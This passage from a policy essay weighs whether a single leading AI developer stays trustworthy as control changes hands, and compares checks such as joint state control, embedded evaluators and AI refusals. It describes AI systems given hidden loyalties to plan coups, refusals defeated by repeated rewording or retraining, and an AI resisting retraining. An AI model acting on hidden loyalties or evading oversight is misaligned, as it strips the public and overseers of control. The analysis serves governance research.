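The researchers had also measured honesty with a personality questionnaire some weeks earlier. Honest leaders made fewer selfish choices at the start, but they were not significantly better at resisting the effect of power. If the same is true of an AI developer, a board that picks an honest chief executive gets better behaviour at first but cannot count on it to last. The effect of power was strongest in leaders with high testosterone, but it also appeared in those with low levels.

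Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019), in *Does power corrupt the mind?*, used a similar game and found that leaders with more followers reasoned about moral questions in a less principled way. Mead et al. (2018) concluded that power corrupts by making people more narcissistic, but they stress that not everyone misuses power. According to the University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism*, they told 206 people that they had the best score on a leadership test, then made only half of them the "boss" of a group task.

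The Swiss games were very different from running an AI company. Their leaders were business students, who earned less than $100 each and made at most 15 decisions. Nobody could punish them for being selfish, whereas a real chief executive faces laws, a board and the press. Bendahan and colleagues note that most leaders consider the chance of getting caught. The lack of punishment limits what we can learn from the games about today's executives, but it makes them more relevant to a single leader who has escaped the usual checks. Power made selfish behaviour more common, but many people also behaved selfishly with very little power. More than half of the weaker leaders in the second experiment broke their own rule at least once.

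### Leaders who think they are doing the right thing

Unlike the students, who knew that they were taking money from others, a leader who seizes a country may believe he is saving it. Davidson and colleagues list several possible motives for a coup, including the belief that not taking power would lead to a global catastrophe. In one of their scenarios, the fictional Nathan Reeves runs a merged American AI project and fears that the Pentagon will turn his technology into weapons. He makes the army's systems secretly loyal to himself. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves surrounds the White House with robots and declares himself head of state.

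Reeves resembles the cautious leader that supporters of a single leader hope for. He worries about what others will do with AI and is willing to use his lead to prevent it. A leader who shuts down other countries' dangerous projects by force reasons in much the same way. A trustworthy leader, as defined at the start, must therefore also accept being checked, which excludes a kind leader who rejects checks because he is sure of his own judgement.

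It may also be impossible to know in advance who would refrain from seizing power. Davidson and colleagues suspect that many people would consider it only if they had an easy chance to do it. A chief executive with a spotless record could sincerely promise never to take over the government and still do so if given the chance, which nobody in that job has ever had.

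## How control of a leading AI project changes hands

A chief executive who promises never to take over the government can promise only for himself, and someone else may have his job when the chance comes. People who favour a single leader usually have a particular company or country in mind, but different people would control it over time.

The person in the top job may not be the one in control. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google, left their executive jobs in 2019, but they still hold a little over half the votes at its parent company, Alphabet. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, makes the daily decisions, but Page and Brin can replace the directors who employ him. Whether Google would be a trustworthy leader therefore depends on all three, and on whoever gets those votes next.

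### How long each claim has to hold

Some claims in the case for a single leader need to hold for longer than others. Suppose a leader takes two years to build a very capable AI and make it safe. The slack claim, that a leader without rivals has time for this, needs to hold only for those two years. If a worse person takes over in the third year, the engineers have already done the safety work. The new controller could still remove the safeguards or train a riskier AI, but no rival would be pushing them to.

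The claim that a good leader will use its power well has to hold for every later controller of the AI, for as long as somebody could use it to take power. Keeping the AI out of politics for two years does not protect anyone in the third year. Nobody can yet say who most of the later controllers will be.

### Successors

In democracies, regular elections can replace the head of state. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful AI models to give the government their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, so officials could no longer use it to demand those results. If the government owned the leading AI project, an election could change who controls it just as quickly. The American presidency has changed hands 13 times since Dwight Eisenhower took office in 1953, about once every six years.

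Companies have no such schedule, and few plan openly for their founders' departure. Anthropic published a plan when it prepared to sell shares to the public. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), an independent trust elects and removes a majority of the board. The seven co-founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Each founder has one vote on how to use that share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so four of them can outvote all the public shareholders on those matters.

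The special share will disappear once most of the founders have gone. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the directors will then serve three-year terms in three groups, which stops newcomers from replacing everyone at once. Anthropic has also planned for someone who does not believe in its mission getting control of the trust's share. In that case, the directors would still have to follow the company's public-benefit rules. The plan cannot determine what sort of people will fill these offices after the founders leave.

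### A boardroom fight at OpenAI

In 2023 a charity's six-member board controlled OpenAI, and a majority of the board could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. On 17 November four members dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Microsoft had put about $13 billion into OpenAI but had no seat on the board, and it learned of the decision shortly before the public did.

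Microsoft then offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to accept unless the directors resigned. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. An outside law firm later concluded that his conduct had not required the board to remove him.

OpenAI's rules gave the board control of the company, but that week showed that the staff and Microsoft together could overrule it. Whether that was good depends on who was right about Altman, but a board that cannot enforce its decision to dismiss the chief executive does not control the company in the sense that matters here.

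The staff's threat to leave worked because they had somewhere else to go. If there were only one leading project, its staff would not, so a board's dismissal of the chief executive would be more likely to stand. That would help the board equally whether or not the dismissal was justified. If AI systems came to do most of the research, a walkout would matter even less, and control might go to whoever the systems obeyed.

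### Investors and mergers

OpenAI's investors wanted it to have a more ordinary corporate structure. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed moving its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. The charity would have kept shares but lost control. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI decided to leave the charity in control.

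OpenAI completed a restructuring in October 2025 that left its charity with about 26 percent of the company and Microsoft with about 27 percent. The charity still appoints the company's directors and can remove them, so formally it remains in control. At first, though, almost the same people sat on both boards, so the charity's directors would mostly have been removing themselves if they had used that power.

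Musk's AI company, xAI, changed owners in February 2026, when his rocket company, SpaceX, bought it in a deal that reportedly valued xAI at $250 billion. Musk controlled both companies before the deal and the combined company after it. xAI's investors became part owners of a much larger business that also launches rockets and runs satellites.

The merger may have made xAI easier to pressure, though. SpaceX earns a lot from NASA and the American military, so an official who disliked something that xAI's chatbot refused to do could now threaten the rocket contracts. No official is known to have done this, but a trustworthy person running xAI would have more to lose by refusing officials now than before the merger.

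Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). The buyers got very little say because of the founders' voting share and the trust. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that Anthropic told buyers its voting rules could make an unwanted merger more difficult. Investors are therefore unlikely to change who controls the company. But the same rules would protect the founders and the trustees if they turned out to be the problem.

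### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A government can influence what an AI refuses without owning the company that makes it. Early in 2026 the American defence department wanted to use Anthropic's AI, Claude, for all lawful purposes. Anthropic would not allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. News reports in February said that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had threatened to compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

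On 3 March Hegseth instead used two procurement laws to bar Anthropic's products from the department's supply chain, as the law firm Steptoe recounts in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic sued in two courts, and they disagreed:

- In August a federal judge in California struck down the exclusion under one of the laws. She found that the department had acted "based on a desire to make a public example" of Anthropic, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).
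- On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the other law, by two votes to one. That law does not require a hostile motive, in the majority's reading.

Under the appeals court's reasoning, a developer that builds refusals into its AI still exercises power over the customer. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation as a breach of its terms. Officials feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during a mission. The majority also accepted that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain the Department of War even if Anthropic could not access the model after delivery, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

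Both sides have a case. An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how its army fights, and soldiers need equipment that works. But a company that refuses to help with mass surveillance is acting as a trustworthy leader should. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) suggests that the ruling may let the government use this power against any American supplier whose restrictions get in its way.

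In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government asked the court to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed similar rulings three times since 2018. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was still a risk.

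Anthropic kept control of Claude and still decides what Claude will refuse. The department decided only whether its own contractors could use Claude. Anthropic says that decision has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

The department could do without Anthropic's products because it could buy AI from other American companies. If Anthropic had been the single leader, barring its products would have left the army with inferior AI. The government would then have had to accept Anthropic's terms or take control of Anthropic.

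### When a government takes over

Some people expect the government to take over a leading private AI project as a matter of course. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that a private project with human-level AI would by default obey its chief executive or its board. The chief executive might outwit or ignore the board. But the company's own government has soldiers and can watch what the company does, so it could step in, or threaten to, once it saw how powerful the company was becoming. The result would be a government project set up in a hurry.

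In *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023) describe a scenario in which fear of a catastrophe leads the American government to nationalise AI. The government and a few allies end up with a monopoly over computing power, algorithms and talent. Pavel and colleagues warn that other governments might respond with crash programmes of their own.

A government takeover would undo any argument for a single leader that rested on a particular chief executive's good character. Supporters of a private single leader have to trust the president in office when the government takes control, and every president after that. The change could be an improvement if the chief executive was reckless and the government was accountable to voters and courts.

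In October 2026 Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. One of its three vice chairs is Emil Michael, the official who calls Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Hegseth is a member, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The group had 120 days to report to the president, making its recommendations due in February 2027.

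The Force has left decisions about what to train and release with AI companies. They made those decisions before October and still did in December, though with more officials watching them. The Force's charter proposes studying whether the law should make companies report security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards. Clayton wants the public to see the government as "the cop on the beat", as quoted in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He also wants developers to answer for what their AI agents do.

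The Justice Department set up its own task force in November to protect American AI from criminals and foreign states. In the same month, voters gave the Democrats majorities in Congress. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says investigations into the companies' dealings with the administration are likely. A company that pleases the president may have to answer to his opponents a few months later.

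A president may also affect who runs a company. The newsletter writer Zvi reported in *AI #195* that Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, had lost its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in November. A week later, Zvi wrote in *AI #196* that Trump had intervened to reinstate him after the stock market fell. This brief newsletter account is thin evidence, but if it is right, a decision that belonged to Nvidia's directors passed for a few days to the president.

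### Stolen models

Someone who steals a model becomes an additional controller alongside the original one. In February 2023 Meta released its LLaMA model to researchers whose applications it had approved. About a week later somebody posted the weights on an internet forum, where anyone could download them. Meta could no longer choose who used the model or take back the copies, but it still decided what its next model would be.

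LLaMA was weak by today's standards, but anyone who stole a single leader's best model would become a second controller, whom nobody had chosen for their character. If the thief worked for a foreign state, the second controller would be that state's ruler. A supporter of a single leader therefore has to trust the project's security guards as well as its chief executive.

### Decisions that drift to the AI

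Control can also pass to the AI systems themselves, without a dismissal, buyout or theft. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this could happen even if no AI tries to seize power. Governments and economies now serve people fairly well partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, they lose that influence. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens than one funded by taxes on their wages.

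Within a company, control might pass to the AI in small steps. At first the AI suggests experiments and a manager chooses among them. The AI's suggestions turn out better than hers, so she starts approving the whole list. When the list grows too long to read, the AI summarizes it for her. Suppose it makes 2,000 decisions a day and she checks 20 at random. If five of the 2,000 weaken the company's safeguards, she has only about a 5 percent chance of seeing any of them. She can still reject any decision, but she no longer knows which ones to reject.

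Kulveit and colleagues think competition is one of the main reasons people hand decisions over to AI. A company that insists on close human oversight will be slower than one that does not, and may go out of business. Aligning each AI with its designers' intentions does not solve this, because the designers are also under pressure to hand decisions over.

One argument for a single leader does not depend on the leader's character. A company without rivals can keep people in charge of its decisions without losing its market to a faster competitor. But pressure to hand control to AI can also come from competition between armies, or between managers seeking promotion inside one company. A leader may also hand over control simply because checking an AI's work is tedious. And if one company paid most of a country's taxes, the government would have more reason to please that company than its voters.

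By late 2026, people in the field were openly arguing about "handoverism", the idea of giving AI systems the power to run the future. Critics accused Anthropic of planning this, and Amodei answered them at length. In *AI #197*, Zvi notes that many people, including him, said they opposed a handover, but that many also saw strong forces pushing towards one. He complains that opposing it is not a plan. A trustworthy leader who opposes a handover could still drift into one.

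### How quickly trust in a leader wears out

Suppose that today's leader is trustworthy, that each year there is a 10 percent chance that control passes to somebody new by one of these routes, and that half of the possible successors are trustworthy. After t years, the chance that nobody new has taken over is 0.9^t. If somebody has, the latest controller is trustworthy half the time. The chance of trustworthy control is therefore

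0.9^t + 0.5 × (1 − 0.9^t)

After five years, 0.9^5 is 0.59, so the chance is 0.59 + 0.5 × 0.41, or 79.5 percent. After ten years it is about 67 percent.

This assumes that a bad controller is as easy to replace as a good one. But a controller with a loyal AI workforce might stay in power permanently. If every bad controller stays, and each year there is a 5 percent chance that a bad successor takes over, the chance that control is still trustworthy after t years falls to 0.95^t.

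| Years from now | If bad controllers can be replaced | If bad controllers stay for good |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.5% | 90% |
| 5 | 79.5% | 77% |
| 10 | 67% | 60% |
| 20 | 56% | 36% |
| 50 | 50% | 8% |

Whether bad controllers can be replaced makes little difference at first, because few have had time to take over and then leave. The difference later becomes very large, because the chance that a good controller is in charge never drops below one half, the share of good successors, if bad ones can be replaced, but keeps falling towards zero if they can't.

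The right-hand column also gives the chance that every controller so far has been trustworthy, even where bad ones can be replaced. For some claims this is the number that matters, because a bad controller may need only a year to publish the weights or put a hidden loyalty into the army's robots, and a better successor would then come too late.

The slack claim holds up much better. If the dangerous part of development takes two years, a trustworthy leader has a 90 percent chance of staying in charge throughout or passing control only to other trustworthy people. Even in the other 10 percent of cases, there is no pressure from rivals.

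The results depend on invented inputs. If four in five successors were trustworthy, the chances after ten years would be 87 percent when bad controllers can be replaced and 82 percent when they cannot. If an elected government ran the project and control changed as often as the American presidency has, about 18 percent a year, the 67 percent would fall to 57 percent. A larger lead may also raise the chance of losing control, because more people would want to run a project that could rule the world.

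A single leader that starts out trustworthy has a 33 percent chance of having an untrustworthy controller after ten years. If three independent developers all start out trustworthy, the chance that at least one of them has an untrustworthy controller after ten years is 69 percent, but the chance that all three do is only about 3 percent. As with accidents, which of these two probabilities matters depends on whether one good developer can stop the others. Real developers would also be less independent than this calculation assumes.

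### When a change of control removes a bad leader

Supporters of a single leader can reply that a change of control can also replace an untrustworthy leader with a trustworthy one. If today's leader is untrustworthy, the same assumptions give a 20.5 percent chance of trustworthy control after five years and 33 percent after ten. The chance would stay at zero if nobody could remove the leader. A change helps if the likely successors are more likely to be trustworthy than the person they replace. If half of the possible successors are trustworthy, someone who gives the current favourites to win the AI race only a 30 percent chance of being trustworthy should want control to change hands.

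But good and bad leaders probably don't lose control equally often. If bad leaders lose it in 30 percent of years and good ones in 5 percent, and, as before, half of successors are good, then in the long run a good leader is in charge 30/(30 + 5), or about 86 percent, of the time. If bad leaders instead lose control in 5 percent of years and good ones in 20 percent, a good leader is in charge 5/(5 + 20), or 20 percent, of the time.

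A trustworthy leader is probably easier to remove than a malevolent one by default. He accepts checks that let other people remove him, while a malevolent leader uses his position to get rid of anyone who might.

Colleagues can remove some leaders but not others, and Soviet history has an example of each. In October 1964 Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues called him back from holiday and made him retire. They had discussed him in secret, they had the authority to dismiss him, and the head of the security police was on their side. Joseph Stalin had killed many of the people who were in a position to remove him, and he ruled until he died.

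Khrushchev's colleagues were able to remove him because they could find out what he was doing, they could talk without his hearing them, and the army and security services obeyed them instead of him. A single AI leader could take away each of these conditions. It could read everyone's messages, and its robots might follow one person's orders whatever the board decided. OpenAI's directors had the authority to dismiss their chief executive in 2023, but their lack of staff support alone was enough to reverse the decision.

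Some of these conditions are easier to secure before anyone has very capable AI. Forethought suggests that several democratic governments should share control of the first such project, so that if one turned authoritarian the others could oppose it. It also suggests that the first agreement should expire after a set number of years, as the early agreement behind Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, did. The governments would then have to renegotiate who is in charge, even if nobody could prove the current controllers had done anything wrong. This works only if the controllers still need the other governments when the agreement expires.

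## Checks that could stand in for trust in the leader

An agreement that expires is one way to limit a leader without relying on the leader's good character. Other proposals would give outsiders access to the leader's AI, restrict what the leading project may do, train its AI to refuse certain orders, or place inspectors inside the project. If these checks worked, supporters of a single leader would not need to find a trustworthy one, because other people could stop a selfish leader from misbehaving.

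Suppose a shop's safe needs two keys. A dishonest manager cannot empty it alone if the accountant holds one of them, but the second lock adds no protection if the manager holds both. Similarly, a check on an AI leader depends on who holds the other key and whether the leader could take it.

### Sharing access with many parties

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers share their most capable AI with several independent groups. Courts, opposition parties and newspapers could then work out what a president or chief executive was planning, because they would have equally capable AI. This would support the claim that a leader will use its power well, since exclusive access to the best AI is one way a leader could seize power.

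Giving a court the same model as the leader may not be enough. If the leader runs 10 million copies for itself and the court can afford only 500, the leader can still do far more work. Davidson and colleagues therefore also want developers to share information about how they use their computing power.

A bad leader could quietly undo this check. It could sell an older model as its newest, or give a hostile newspaper a slower service. Customers can now detect this by trying another company's AI, but with a single leader they would have no comparable AI to try.

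Sharing access also weakens the leader's protection against misuse, because criminals could get the AI through any of the groups that have it. The leader could hold back only the deadliest abilities, since an opposition party needs an AI that is good at law and strategy, not one that can design viruses. But a malevolent leader would then decide which abilities count as deadly.

### A project that only pre-trains models

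Developers build a model in two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns from an enormous amount of data, which takes a great deal of computing power. In post-training, developers shape it into something useful, such as an assistant that answers questions.

One proposal would limit a single project to pre-training models, testing them for catastrophic dangers, and doing the post-training needed for that work, including making AI agents that help with its research. More than five private companies would turn its models into products, sell access to them and check their safety for particular uses.

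The proposal tries to keep a single leader's freedom to slow down while removing most of its power. No other Western project could scale up pre-training, so none could force this one to hurry, though a Chinese project still could. The private companies would compete for customers, so the project could not charge monopoly prices or spend its profits on lobbying.

But the project would still have the most capable AI in the West. Its research agents could help the project's head plan a coup, and the ban would work only if outsiders could see what the agents were doing. All the companies would also start from the same models, so a hidden loyalty that survived post-training could end up in every product.

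Hadshar and Davidson's objection to merged projects also applies here, because restrictions like these are only policy, and dropping them is easier than escaping competition.

Suppose the law requires the project to hand over each new model within 60 days. During a crisis with China, the project asks to withhold one for six months on security grounds. The ministry that decides relies on the project for its own AI, and the companies that object have no other supplier. If an ordinary company withheld its best product for six months, it would lose customers to its rivals even if no ministry acted.

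Competition also depends partly on policy, since a government can merge companies or let one buy the others. But people usually notice a merger, whereas a project could weaken a rule through a series of exemptions that few people hear about.

### Joint control by several states

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a single project that nine governments would control together. The members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries essential to making advanced chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. These governments would ban large training runs outside the project unless the project approved them. The ban would give the project time for safety work and a legal way to stop unsafe projects in member countries.

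The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The other eight founders would together have 15 percent, which would bring the United States to 67 percent, just over two thirds, if they all supported it. Almost any one of them could therefore block a major decision unless countries that joined later voted with the United States.

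One of the major decisions is how the AI should behave, and Forethought wants the rules to prevent it from being loyal to any one country or person. But enforcing the treaty is also a major decision, and the other members together have only 48 percent of the votes, so the United States could veto any action against itself.

The United States' share of the votes could also grow. Companies could buy some of the 23 percent of shares reserved for later members, but those shares would not carry votes. If companies bought all 23 percent and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, just over two thirds. The only remaining limit on it would be the need for six governments to agree.

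The proposal also includes physical checks. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have kill switches for the data centres. The project would encrypt each model's weights and give each founder a part, for example through Shamir's secret sharing.

Suppose, for example, that the secret is 7 and each country gets one point on the line y = 7 + 3x, which has a height of 7 at x = 0. Japan gets (1, 10) and Germany gets (2, 13). Japan alone learns nothing about the secret, because a line through its point could have any height at x = 0. Together, Japan and Germany can draw the line and read off the 7. A more complicated curve could require six countries to combine their points.

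Dividing control among countries makes a dictatorship less likely if their politics are independent. Suppose each of the nine founding governments has a 10 percent chance of turning authoritarian. A major decision needs at least six of them to agree, and the chance that six or more turn authoritarian is about 1 in 16,000. But democracies influence one another, and the countries are not equally powerful.

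An authoritarian American president might not need anyone's approval. The project has to put the weights together to run a model, so soldiers who seized an American data centre might get a working copy. The other governments could try their kill switches, but the soldiers might have disabled the switches. Forethought doubts that the United States would accept the switches at all, and mentions a milder version in which each founder can destroy only its own chips, so the president would lose the chips abroad but keep the American ones.

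A Forethought note tentatively favours an international project but raises concerns about bureaucracy and concentrated power. Its author has since become more hesitant, partly because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment.

### AI systems that refuse their maker

Rulers depend on people who can refuse illegal orders, and an obedient AI workforce would remove that check. Davidson and colleagues want developers to build refusal into the AI, with written rules that require it to obey the law and not help with a coup. They also want AI that does AI research to refuse to get around security or give the next model a hidden loyalty, even if the chief executive asks.

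The wording of such rules matters. In one of the paper's scenarios, some engineers want their company's AI to refuse unethical orders as well as illegal ones, but managers block this by arguing that it would hurt productivity. The finished AI would therefore help insert a hidden loyalty if no law forbade it.

AI refusals may also be less reliable than human ones because every copy of an AI is alike. If a plot needs 40 employees, each with a 10 percent chance of refusing, the chance that they all go along is 0.9^40, or about 1.5 percent. Suppose the plot instead needs only one AI, which refuses 99 percent of the time. If the chief executive rewords the request 200 times and each attempt is independent, the AI has about an 87 percent chance of agreeing at least once. His attempts would leave a record, but that helps only if somebody he does not control reads it.

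A malevolent leader might not need to persuade the AI to help him. Anyone who controls a model's weights can often train it to stop refusing, as people do with open models. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend security strong enough to keep even senior executives from using a model without its safeguards. But the leader would appoint the head of security, so someone outside the company would have to control some of the security measures. For example, an army could install updates to its robots only after its own inspectors had approved them.

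Refusal can also go too far. Developers need to be able to correct a misaligned AI, so it would be dangerous for the AI to resist retraining whenever it judged its maker illegitimate. The danger would be smaller if the AI could only decline a task and report the request. Governments may dislike even this much refusal. American officials cited Claude's refusals when they defended excluding Anthropic from military supply chains.

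### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with about the same access as employees, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do this too. Such evaluators could find out whether a leader was using its slack for safety and whether its systems were hiding anything. The two companies have since given evaluators very different terms.

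Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a business group together, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

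In October Anthropic gave company computers, office space and access to internal tools to six people from METR, the nonprofit that studied OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. METR can publish its findings without prior approval, though Anthropic can make limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* says METR can also say publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether METR agrees with the removals. Another evaluator, SecureBio, which studies biological risks, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

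METR used its rights three weeks later in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid speeding up other developers. That may be a good reason, but a single leader could give it too, and outsiders would know too little to dispute it.

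OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the evaluators. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to get around their developers' controls, and Apollo may explain the limits of its work in public.

The terms fall well short of an employee's access:

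- Apollo can speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its evaluators, they have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. No evaluator can read the company's internal messages, as one researcher complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).
- Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something.
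- Transluce has six weeks and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- None of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out.

OpenAI told the broadcaster that no standards yet exist for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Zvi thinks the programme is worth having but does not fulfil Altman's promise.

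The staff who talk to evaluators also need protection. In October OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of the two, Mikita Balesni, said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whoever is right about the dismissals, evaluators will learn less if employees are afraid to talk to them.

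Evaluators may also need the leader's help to understand what they find. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or overconfident. If only the leader had AI good enough for such work, evaluators would have to rely on the system they were inspecting.

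The current assessments are also a poor test for abuse of power. Apollo looks for models that covertly work against their developers' intentions. A model secretly loyal to the chief executive might pass, because it does what at least one developer intended.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks. But a bank cannot send its inspectors away, and Anthropic and OpenAI let their evaluators in voluntarily. A reckless leader might never invite evaluators, and a malevolent one could invite them while it was weak and dismiss them later.

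### Which checks would last

Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many of their proposed checks. They think some, such as government oversight and terms of service built into the technology, are safer because a leader cannot remove them alone. Checks that cost little and have wide support are also harder to remove.

The table compares what a leader would have to do to remove each check and how likely outsiders are to notice.

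| Check | How a leader could remove it | What outsiders would notice |
|---|---|---|
| AI refusals | Retrain the AI | Nothing, unless somebody else inspects the weights |
| Shared access | Give others a weaker model | Little, with no rival model to compare |
| Pre-training only | Win exemptions from the government | Some of the exemptions |
| Embedded evaluators | Restrict or end their access | Their complaints or departure |
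| Government oversight | Win over or defy officials and courts | An open conflict, unless officials cooperate |
| Joint control by states | Seize the weights and data centres | A break with eight allies |

Joint control is probably the hardest check to remove because the other governments would hold chips on their own territory. They could also stop supplying the machines that make new ones. But the leader's existing chips would keep working, so a cutoff would take time to affect it, and its AI might eventually help it build its own supply.

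Government oversight is the next hardest check to remove, at least for a private leader. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. OpenAI can defend itself in court, but it cannot cancel the case the way it could cancel a contract with an evaluator. Oversight is much weaker if the government itself runs the leading project.

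A malevolent leader is most likely to target the checks he can remove without anyone noticing. AI refusals are therefore a weak protection on their own, but a much stronger one if a foreign government or a court has to approve any change to the AI.

Davidson and colleagues also recommend that armies buy AI from several suppliers, but with a single leader, armies could do this only by accepting inferior systems. They advise governments not to centralise AI development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. They want the checks in place before AI can give a coup plotter meaningful help. Powerful people have a reason to agree to limits now, since none of them can be sure of ending up in charge.

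### Slowing down without a single leader

If a single leader is attractive mainly because it has time for safety work, several developers might get that time another way. In Gan's model, for example, a shared rule limiting capability research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 6 percent, even if the labs' owners are entirely selfish.

But the rule has to bind every lab. A voluntary promise would not last, because each lab would gain by speeding up again while the others kept to the slower pace. The rule therefore needs a regulator that can see what the labs are doing.

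Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) explains that how much a regulator has to see depends on the rule. To enforce minimum shares of computing power for safety research and customers, the regulator must know how labs classify their computing. To limit researchers to models at least nine months old, it must know which models they use. A cap on the danger itself, such as a 1 percent risk of catastrophe per company per month, requires somebody to measure that danger. This may be the hardest requirement to meet, since nobody has a reliable way to do it.

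A national rule would not bind foreign labs, so a country that slows down could lose its lead. Gan represents this risk as a deadline that allows no stage of development to arrive more than 12 months late. In an illustrative scenario, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows unless labs did more safety research. They would have to halve the danger about 5.8 times, which would take about 17 months, at 2.9 months per halving, if they put all their computing power into safety.

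Development at full speed takes 18 months, so the deadline allows 30. Labs can meet both the cap and the deadline only if safety research is at least 17/30 (about 57 percent) as productive as Gan assumes. If it is less productive, the country has to accept more danger or a longer delay. A single Western leader with a Chinese rival close behind would face the same choice.

According to Gan, publishing all capability findings at once would also remove the reason to race, partly because no lab could then get ahead. It would also change how each lab weighs speed against danger. If one of three racing labs speeds up enough to finish a month earlier, it gains the whole month but counts only a third of the added danger. If the labs share everything, the same extra work speeds up all three by a third of a month, and the lab still counts a third of the danger. Its gain now matches its share of the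 danger, so it chooses the same pace as under the common rule.

Gan describes this as an ideal and gives three reasons why real publication would fall short:

- If labs publish late, each has a head start until it publishes.
- If they keep some research private, they can still race on that part.
- Foreign rivals can read the findings too, and the model leaves them out.

Criminals could use the findings as well, so full publication might give up much of the protection against misuse that a single leader offers. Gan's model does not include this drawback, because the catastrophe in it comes from misaligned AI. Publication would protect better against abuse of power, since nobody could keep the best methods secret.

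The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 resembles the checks on a leader more than a common rule. The six companies that signed it promised internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the results. The Accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and sets no limit on how fast the companies develop AI. In Gan's model, it doesn't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from hurrying.

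Its audits could still make AI safer. If they led every lab to raise its safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe in the model would fall from 75 to about 54 percent, but the labs would also raise their capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The same safety effort under a common rule would lower the chance to about 4 percent. If audits instead made safety research a quarter more productive, the chance would fall to 63 percent if the labs kept their old speed, but they would speed up and raise it to 66 percent. Gan does not model how well the audits would work.

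The Accord leaves open the possibility that its four steps could become law. That would make them harder to drop, but each company would still choose its own speed.

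## Whether anything in the case survives a bad leader

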